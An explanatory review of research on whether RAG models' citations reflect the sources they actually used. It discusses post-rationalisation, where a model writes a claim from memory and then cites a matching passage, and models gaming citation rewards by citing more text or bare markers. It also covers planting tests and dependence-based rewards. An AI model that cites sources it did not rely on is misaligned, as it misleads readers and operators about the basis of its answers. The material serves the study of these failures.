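A model that learned the opening date of Harrow Bridge in training can write the date from memory and then cite [1] because that source contains the same date. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.

Neither the citation loss nor the faithfulness penalty can detect post-rationalisation, in which a model writes a claim from memory and then finds a source to cite for it. If the model remembers a date and then cites [1], the finished sentence is the same as if it had taken the date from [1], so the faithfulness penalty is also the same. The citation loss trains the model to find a passage that fits an existing sentence, which is the second step of post-rationalisation.

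More generally, let $x$ be the question with its passages and $x'$ the same question with one passage removed or changed. Every term in the combined objective depends only on the probabilities $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, but whether the model relies on a passage depends on how these differ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$. Two models with the same probabilities on $x$ get the same loss, even if removing the passages that give the date would change one model's answer and not the other's.

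Over a whole training set, the terms can still discourage answers from memory. Suppose a developer changes the opening date to 1931 in both [1] and [3]. A model that keeps writing 1932 now makes an unsupported claim, and the penalty rises. But this only teaches the model to follow the passages when they conflict with its memory. When they agree, the loss is the same whether the model used the passages or its memory.

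A large language model acting as judge can't tell whether the model used its sources either, because the judge also reads only the finished text. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a search agent with a judge that scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. The judge also deducts points for irrelevant citations, so the agent can't gain by citing everything. An answer written from memory with well-chosen citations would still get full marks, as it would under the citation reward in *DR Tulu*.

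### Planting words in another passage

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. Under the test the paper derives from this definition, adding irrelevant text to the input should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

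The researchers ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, using five passages for each. They then appended a short phrase that the model had cited, typically about four tokens long, to a different passage. In one case, the model had named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

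| Passage that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of the trials in which the phrase reappeared. The abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of 476 selected trials in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. The share falls to 39 per cent when all 702 trials of that kind are counted. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model also cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original one.

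An altered passage might have contained the whole claim by chance. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage, and it wrote the original phrase again in 14 to 21 per cent of cases. With only the passages it had originally cited, it did so in roughly 30 to 40 per cent. They conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim. The low rate for the original passages could mean either that the citations were unfaithful or merely that the model's wording is unstable.

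### A control for the planting test

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with stricter rules. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite an altered passage only in place of the one it originally cited. Software selected the four consecutive words with the most characters from the claim and added them to the end of another passage.

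For "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]", the software would select "Harrow Bridge opened in" and could append it to [2], which still would not give the opening date. If the model then wrote "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [2]", its citation would have moved to the passage with the added words, although [1] was still available and unchanged. In one case from the study, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited that summary instead.

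A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so the researchers subtract the rate without the planted words:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

When the passage is one of the original five and the model did not cite it for the claim, the citation rate without the four planted words must be zero, because removing them restores the original input and greedy decoding reproduces the original answer. When the researchers swapped in a passage from another question, they had to measure this rate, and the models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

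The control matters most when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another claim. If any citation of that passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 per cent with planting and 100 per cent without it. The rate with planting mainly reflects how the researchers chose the passages, but without the control it would look like widespread post-rationalisation. Counting only citations for the claim in question removes this problem and gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

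Khan and Bhuyan also dropped Wallat and colleagues' rule of counting only answers in which the phrase reappears. The selected words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nothing had been planted, so their reappearance mainly shows that the model repeats itself.

### Three agents trained to answer correctly

The same study tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded when their final answers matched a reference, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. The table shows how often each model cited a previously uncited passage after words were planted in it. HAGRID is a set of questions about Wikipedia content.

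| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the original model. R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

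The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. A fall of that size would halve the original model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and the rate on RAGTruth is too low to fall that far. The results therefore rule out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. The agents had been trained to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five given passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, so the remaining answers may not be fully comparable.

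None of the three agents was rewarded for its citations. The study shows that rewarding correct answers does not noticeably improve citation, but it did not test a citation loss, a faithfulness penalty or a citation reward. No published study seems to have trained a model with one of these and then run the planting test, so their effect on post-rationalisation remains unknown.

Even a lower rate after such training would be hard to interpret. A citation loss could teach a model not to cite [2] just because it contains "Harrow Bridge opened in". The citation would then stay on [1], but the model could still be writing the date from memory. The test detects only one kind of post-rationalisation, in which the citation follows matching words. A citation that moves to [2] doesn't prove that the answer came from memory either, because the model may have read the date in [1] and then chosen the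 wrong marker.

Citing the altered passage could also count as following instructions, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

They propose turning the test into a training penalty. After the model writes an answer, software plants some of the answer's words in an uncited passage, runs the model again on this altered input, $x'$, and penalises it if the citation moves. This would target the model's response to $x'$, which the usual loss terms ignore. But the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so the model might learn to ignore the ends of passages instead of reading the passages more carefully.

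### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The instructions told it to cite the document only if it used it. With the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", it should write "Kampala [1]", and with an irrelevant document it should answer from memory and end the sentence.

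They then used activation patching, which copies the internal activity of one component from one run into the other. If this changes the model's preference between an opening bracket and a full stop, the component influences the decision to cite. With $d$ as the difference between the raw scores of the two tokens, the effect of copying from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

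If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the component restores half of the difference.

No single component controlled whether the model cited a document. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the network removed more than 60 per cent of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. Citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity. Replacing the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activity at the answer was not among the most decisive influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

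Citing was also partly separate from answering. Amplifying the relevant components by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening a more strictly selected set of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

The experiment may overstate how shallow the decision is. The irrelevant documents had the same structure as the relevant ones but stated facts about other subjects, so a matching entity reliably indicated a useful document. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but not its capital, just as [2] names Harrow Bridge but not its opening date. The study also covers only one model, and it mostly tests whether the model cites a single document, not which of several it chooses. Because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, they could not show how far answering and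 citing share components.

Another approach reads citations from the model's internal activity instead of training the model to write citation markers. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, selects one attention head and records which source sentences it attends to while the model writes each clause. The method reached citation F1 scores between 82.7 and 86.4, but GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the answers, so the scores do not show whether the model used them. The selection process also favoured a head that attends to sentences similar in meaning to the answer, and this similarity does not establish that those sentences caused the answer.

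### Removing a passage

A more direct test of reliance is to remove the cited passage and see how the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that removes each retrieved passage in turn, generates a new answer and measures how much the wording and citations change. The paper also explains why a change is easier to interpret than no change. For example, if the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.99 with [1] and 0.6 without it, greedy decoding writes 1932 both times, so the large effect on its probability isn't visible in the answer.

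In their worked example, removing one of the cited sources had little effect on the output, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed it. They switched off the removal test in their full evaluation of 7,405 questions to save computation, so their results don't show how common such mismatches are. Their system also labels a passage influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, so about half of the passages always get that label.

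Comparing probabilities avoids the problem with unchanged wording. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use them to reward citations without any human labels. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ the full set of source text and $E$ the text that the statement cites. They calculate two quantities:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

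The drop is large if the model would be unlikely to write the statement without the cited text. The hold is high if the cited text alone is enough. Adding them cancels the probability with the full text:

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose the model gives "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge" a probability of 0.8 with all three passages, 0.9 with only [2] and 0.01 without [2]. Citing [2] gives a reward of ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.50. If the model cites [3] instead, the statement has a probability of 0.01 with only [3] and 0.8 without it, so the reward is −4.38. The reward clearly favors the right passage, and calculating it doesn't require an entailment checker to judge whether [2] supports the statement.

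To train a model, the researchers keep each statement fixed, sample ten possible citations for it and select the one with the highest reward. They then use the original and improved answers as preference pairs for SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned on cited answers. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, the model's average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also selected from ten candidates. Its score for answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

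On HotpotQA, where questions need evidence from more than one document, Chuang and colleagues compared several ways to choose among the same ten candidates.

| Selection by | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Probability of the citation itself | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Drop only | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Hold only | 67.0 | 93.4 |
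| Drop and hold | 68.8 | 93.4 |

In this comparison, the probability the model gave to a citation, which is what a citation loss trains, did not help show whether the model had used the source. How much the source changed the probability of the statement was a better guide. But the citation probabilities came from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show what a citation loss would have achieved if used from the start.

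A model can also increase its reward by citing more text. Selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them without correction learned to write longer citations. Its average citation grew to 152.9 tokens, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its starting score. The researchers prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the dispreferred answers, so that citation length no longer distinguished them from the preferred answers. With this correction, F1 reached 71.5.

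These results still depend on GPT-4o judging whether the cited text supports the statement. They show that a reward based on reliance can improve citation correctness, but Chuang and colleagues report no separate test of whether the trained model's citations identify the text it used.

### When the answer is known or a passage is duplicated

The Harrow Bridge passages show where removal tests fail. The model might already know the designer from training and give the statement a probability of 0.7 even without [2]. The opening date is a different problem, because both [1] and [3] contain it. The table applies the SelfCite reward to invented probabilities.

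| Statement and citation | With only the cited text | Without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, not known from training, citing [2] | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Designer, known from training, citing [2] | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Designer, known from training, citing [3] | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| Opening date, citing [1] | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Opening date, citing [3] | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
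| Opening date, citing [1][3] | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |

For the known designer, [2] still scores higher than [3], but the gap shrinks from almost 9 to 0.38, so small random differences between contexts could reverse the order. A model that hardly used [2] would still get a higher reward for citing it than for citing nothing. With no citation, $E$ is empty, and the formula compares the statement's probability without any sources to its probability given all of them, which would give about ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13.

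For the date, removing [1] makes almost no difference because the model can read the same fact in [3], even if it relied entirely on [1] in the original run. Only removing both passages has a large effect, so the reward strongly favours citing both. This is reasonable because each passage supports the claim, but it doesn't show which one the model used.

Changing the passages gives more information than removing them. If a developer changes the date in [1] to 1931 and leaves [3] alone, an answer of 1931 suggests that the model follows [1]. But the passages now conflict, and a model may handle conflicting sources differently from sources that agree. If it still answers 1932, it may have switched to [3] or to memory because [1] had changed. Wallat and colleagues also note that a model that originally relied on a document could respond to a change in it by using other evidence, so they leave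 this kind of test to future work, once researchers can follow the model's internal process more closely.

### CTRL-RAG: rewarding answers that depend on their evidence

The SelfCite reward chooses citations for statements that the model has already written. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead reward the answer itself for depending on the evidence. Each training question comes with a labelled set of supporting documents, $\mathcal{D}^+$, among the retrieved documents $\mathcal{D}$. The evidential contribution of an answer $y$ is the largest fall in its log-likelihood when one supporting document is missing:

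$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log P(y \mid q, \mathcal{D}) - \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}^+} \log P(y \mid q, \mathcal{D} \setminus \{d\})$$

where $q$ is the question. The reward ignores contributions below a threshold $\tau$ and divides the rest by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, $T$:

$$R_{\text{CLR}}(y) = \frac{\mathcal{E}(y)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{E}(y) > \tau]}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose an answer gives both the opening date and the designer in 16 tokens. Its log-likelihood is −0.50 with all the passages, −0.60 without [1], −5.10 without [2] and −0.55 without [3]. The most critical passage is [2], so the contribution is 4.6 and the reward is 4.6/4, or 1.15. An answer that gives only the date might have a log-likelihood of −0.20 with all the passages and −0.25 without [1]. Its contribution is 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 it gets no reward, although it is correct and fully supported. The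 formula removes only one passage at a time, so it also can't detect that the model used a passage if another passage contains the same information.

Dividing the contribution by the square root of the answer's length is a compromise. Without a correction for length, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the length limit, because every additional token could add to the contribution. Dividing by the full length kept answers from growing but also hindered learning. With the square root, answers grew at first and then their length stabilized.

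An answer can also depend strongly on a document that is wrong, so Tan and colleagues combine the reward with a check for the reference answer. They rescale the rewards within each group of sampled answers to run from 0 to 1, then set the reward to 0 for any answer that doesn't contain the reference answer. But rescaling also sets the lowest reward in each group to 0, so the answer that depends least on the documents gets the same reward as a wrong one, even if it is correct.

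PRGB, the benchmark used to test the rewards, replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. The citation reward in this comparison is the share of supporting documents whose markers appear anywhere in the output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Accuracy reward | Citation reward | $R_{\text{CLR}}$ | $R_{\text{CLR}}$ × accuracy |
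|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without | 74.1 | 76.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without | 73.8 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

Tan and colleagues write that their reward beat the alternatives by more than 3 points in every comparison, but its lead over the accuracy reward ranged from 0 to 3.6 points. The combined reward led by 1.0 to 3.0 points. In a separate comparison, adding the two parts of the reward gave 80.0 on PRGB, against 79.3 for multiplying them, but multiplying did better on the other questions, with 83.7 against 82.7.

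The citation reward raised the scores by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. This is the closest available evidence on whether rewarding citations makes a model use its sources, and it suggests a small effect. But the reward was crude, because an answer to the Harrow Bridge question would get full marks for ending in [1][2][3], regardless of what it said. Another limitation is that PRGB measures whether the model gets its answers from the documents, but not whether each citation identifies the right document.

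After training, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 83.8 per cent with documents and 27.9 per cent without, a gap of 55.9 points. The gap grew by 6 points during training, while accuracy without documents stayed about the same. The model therefore got more from its documents on average, but this comparison doesn't show which individual answers came from memory.

The reward could also encourage a model to cite a document without using it. A marker such as [2] becomes much less likely when document 2 is removed from the input, so the answer's log-likelihood falls even if the claim before the marker came from memory. In an example from Tan and colleagues, document numbers were among the tokens with the highest contributions. SelfCite reduces this problem by scoring the statement without its own citation, and CTRL-RAG could do the same by leaving markers out of the calculation. Copied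 sentences have a similar advantage, because a model can predict them easily with the document and hardly at all without it.

A reward for dependence may also produce little of it. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied reasoning rather than citations, added such a reward, but the measured dependence gap was 0.080 after training, compared with 0.126 for the original model.

### Does it matter to the reader?

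On one view, citation correctness is enough, and measuring whether the model relied on its sources wastes effort. A reader who opens [1] and finds that Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 has verified the claim, and the date is true whether the model took it from [1] or from its training data. Human writers also look up sources for things they already know, and nobody calls their references misleading if the sources support the claims.

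This is largely right for a reader who checks every claim. In ordinary use, a citation based on shared words either points to a passage that supports the claim or fails a proper check. Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalisation defeats a careful reader, who opens the cited passage, finds the claim's wording and is reassured. But they had planted that wording in their experiment, and a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the" should not satisfy anyone who reads the rest of the passage, which is a cartoon's plot.

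But checking one passage doesn't reveal what the model ignored. Suppose a fourth passage, from the official record, said that the bridge opened in 1933. A model that remembered 1932 could cite [1] and ignore the official record. The citation would be correct, but a reader who opened only [1] would not learn that the sources disagree. A model can also overlook a passage without relying on memory, so a test of reliance would not catch every such case. Checking the answer for contradictions with all the retrieved passages is a more direct remedy.

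Many readers judge an answer by the reputation of its sources without checking them. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about medicine and law, where a reader may be unable to assess a complicated document. If a model writes a dosage from memory and then cites a respected guideline, the dosage appears to have the guideline's authority even though the model didn't use it. They cite evidence that misleading explanations can increase trust, but acknowledge that nobody has shown the same effect for misleading citations.

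Reliance on the source matters more to the people who run the system. A company that corrects a mistake in a policy document needs to know whether the model's answers will change. They will if the model relies on the document, but a model that answers from memory may repeat the old rule. An auditor who asks why a purchasing agent approved a supplier also needs to know whether the agent used the policy it cited, because a policy can agree with a decision without being the reason for it.

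Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. Leaving out the citation would be honest about where the answer came from, but the reader would lose a passage that could be used to check the claim. Showing the supporting passage and the origin of the answer separately would serve both purposes. However, labeling the origin would require a reliable test of whether the model used a passage, and removing passages one at a time is not reliable when the model already knows the fact or two passages contain it.
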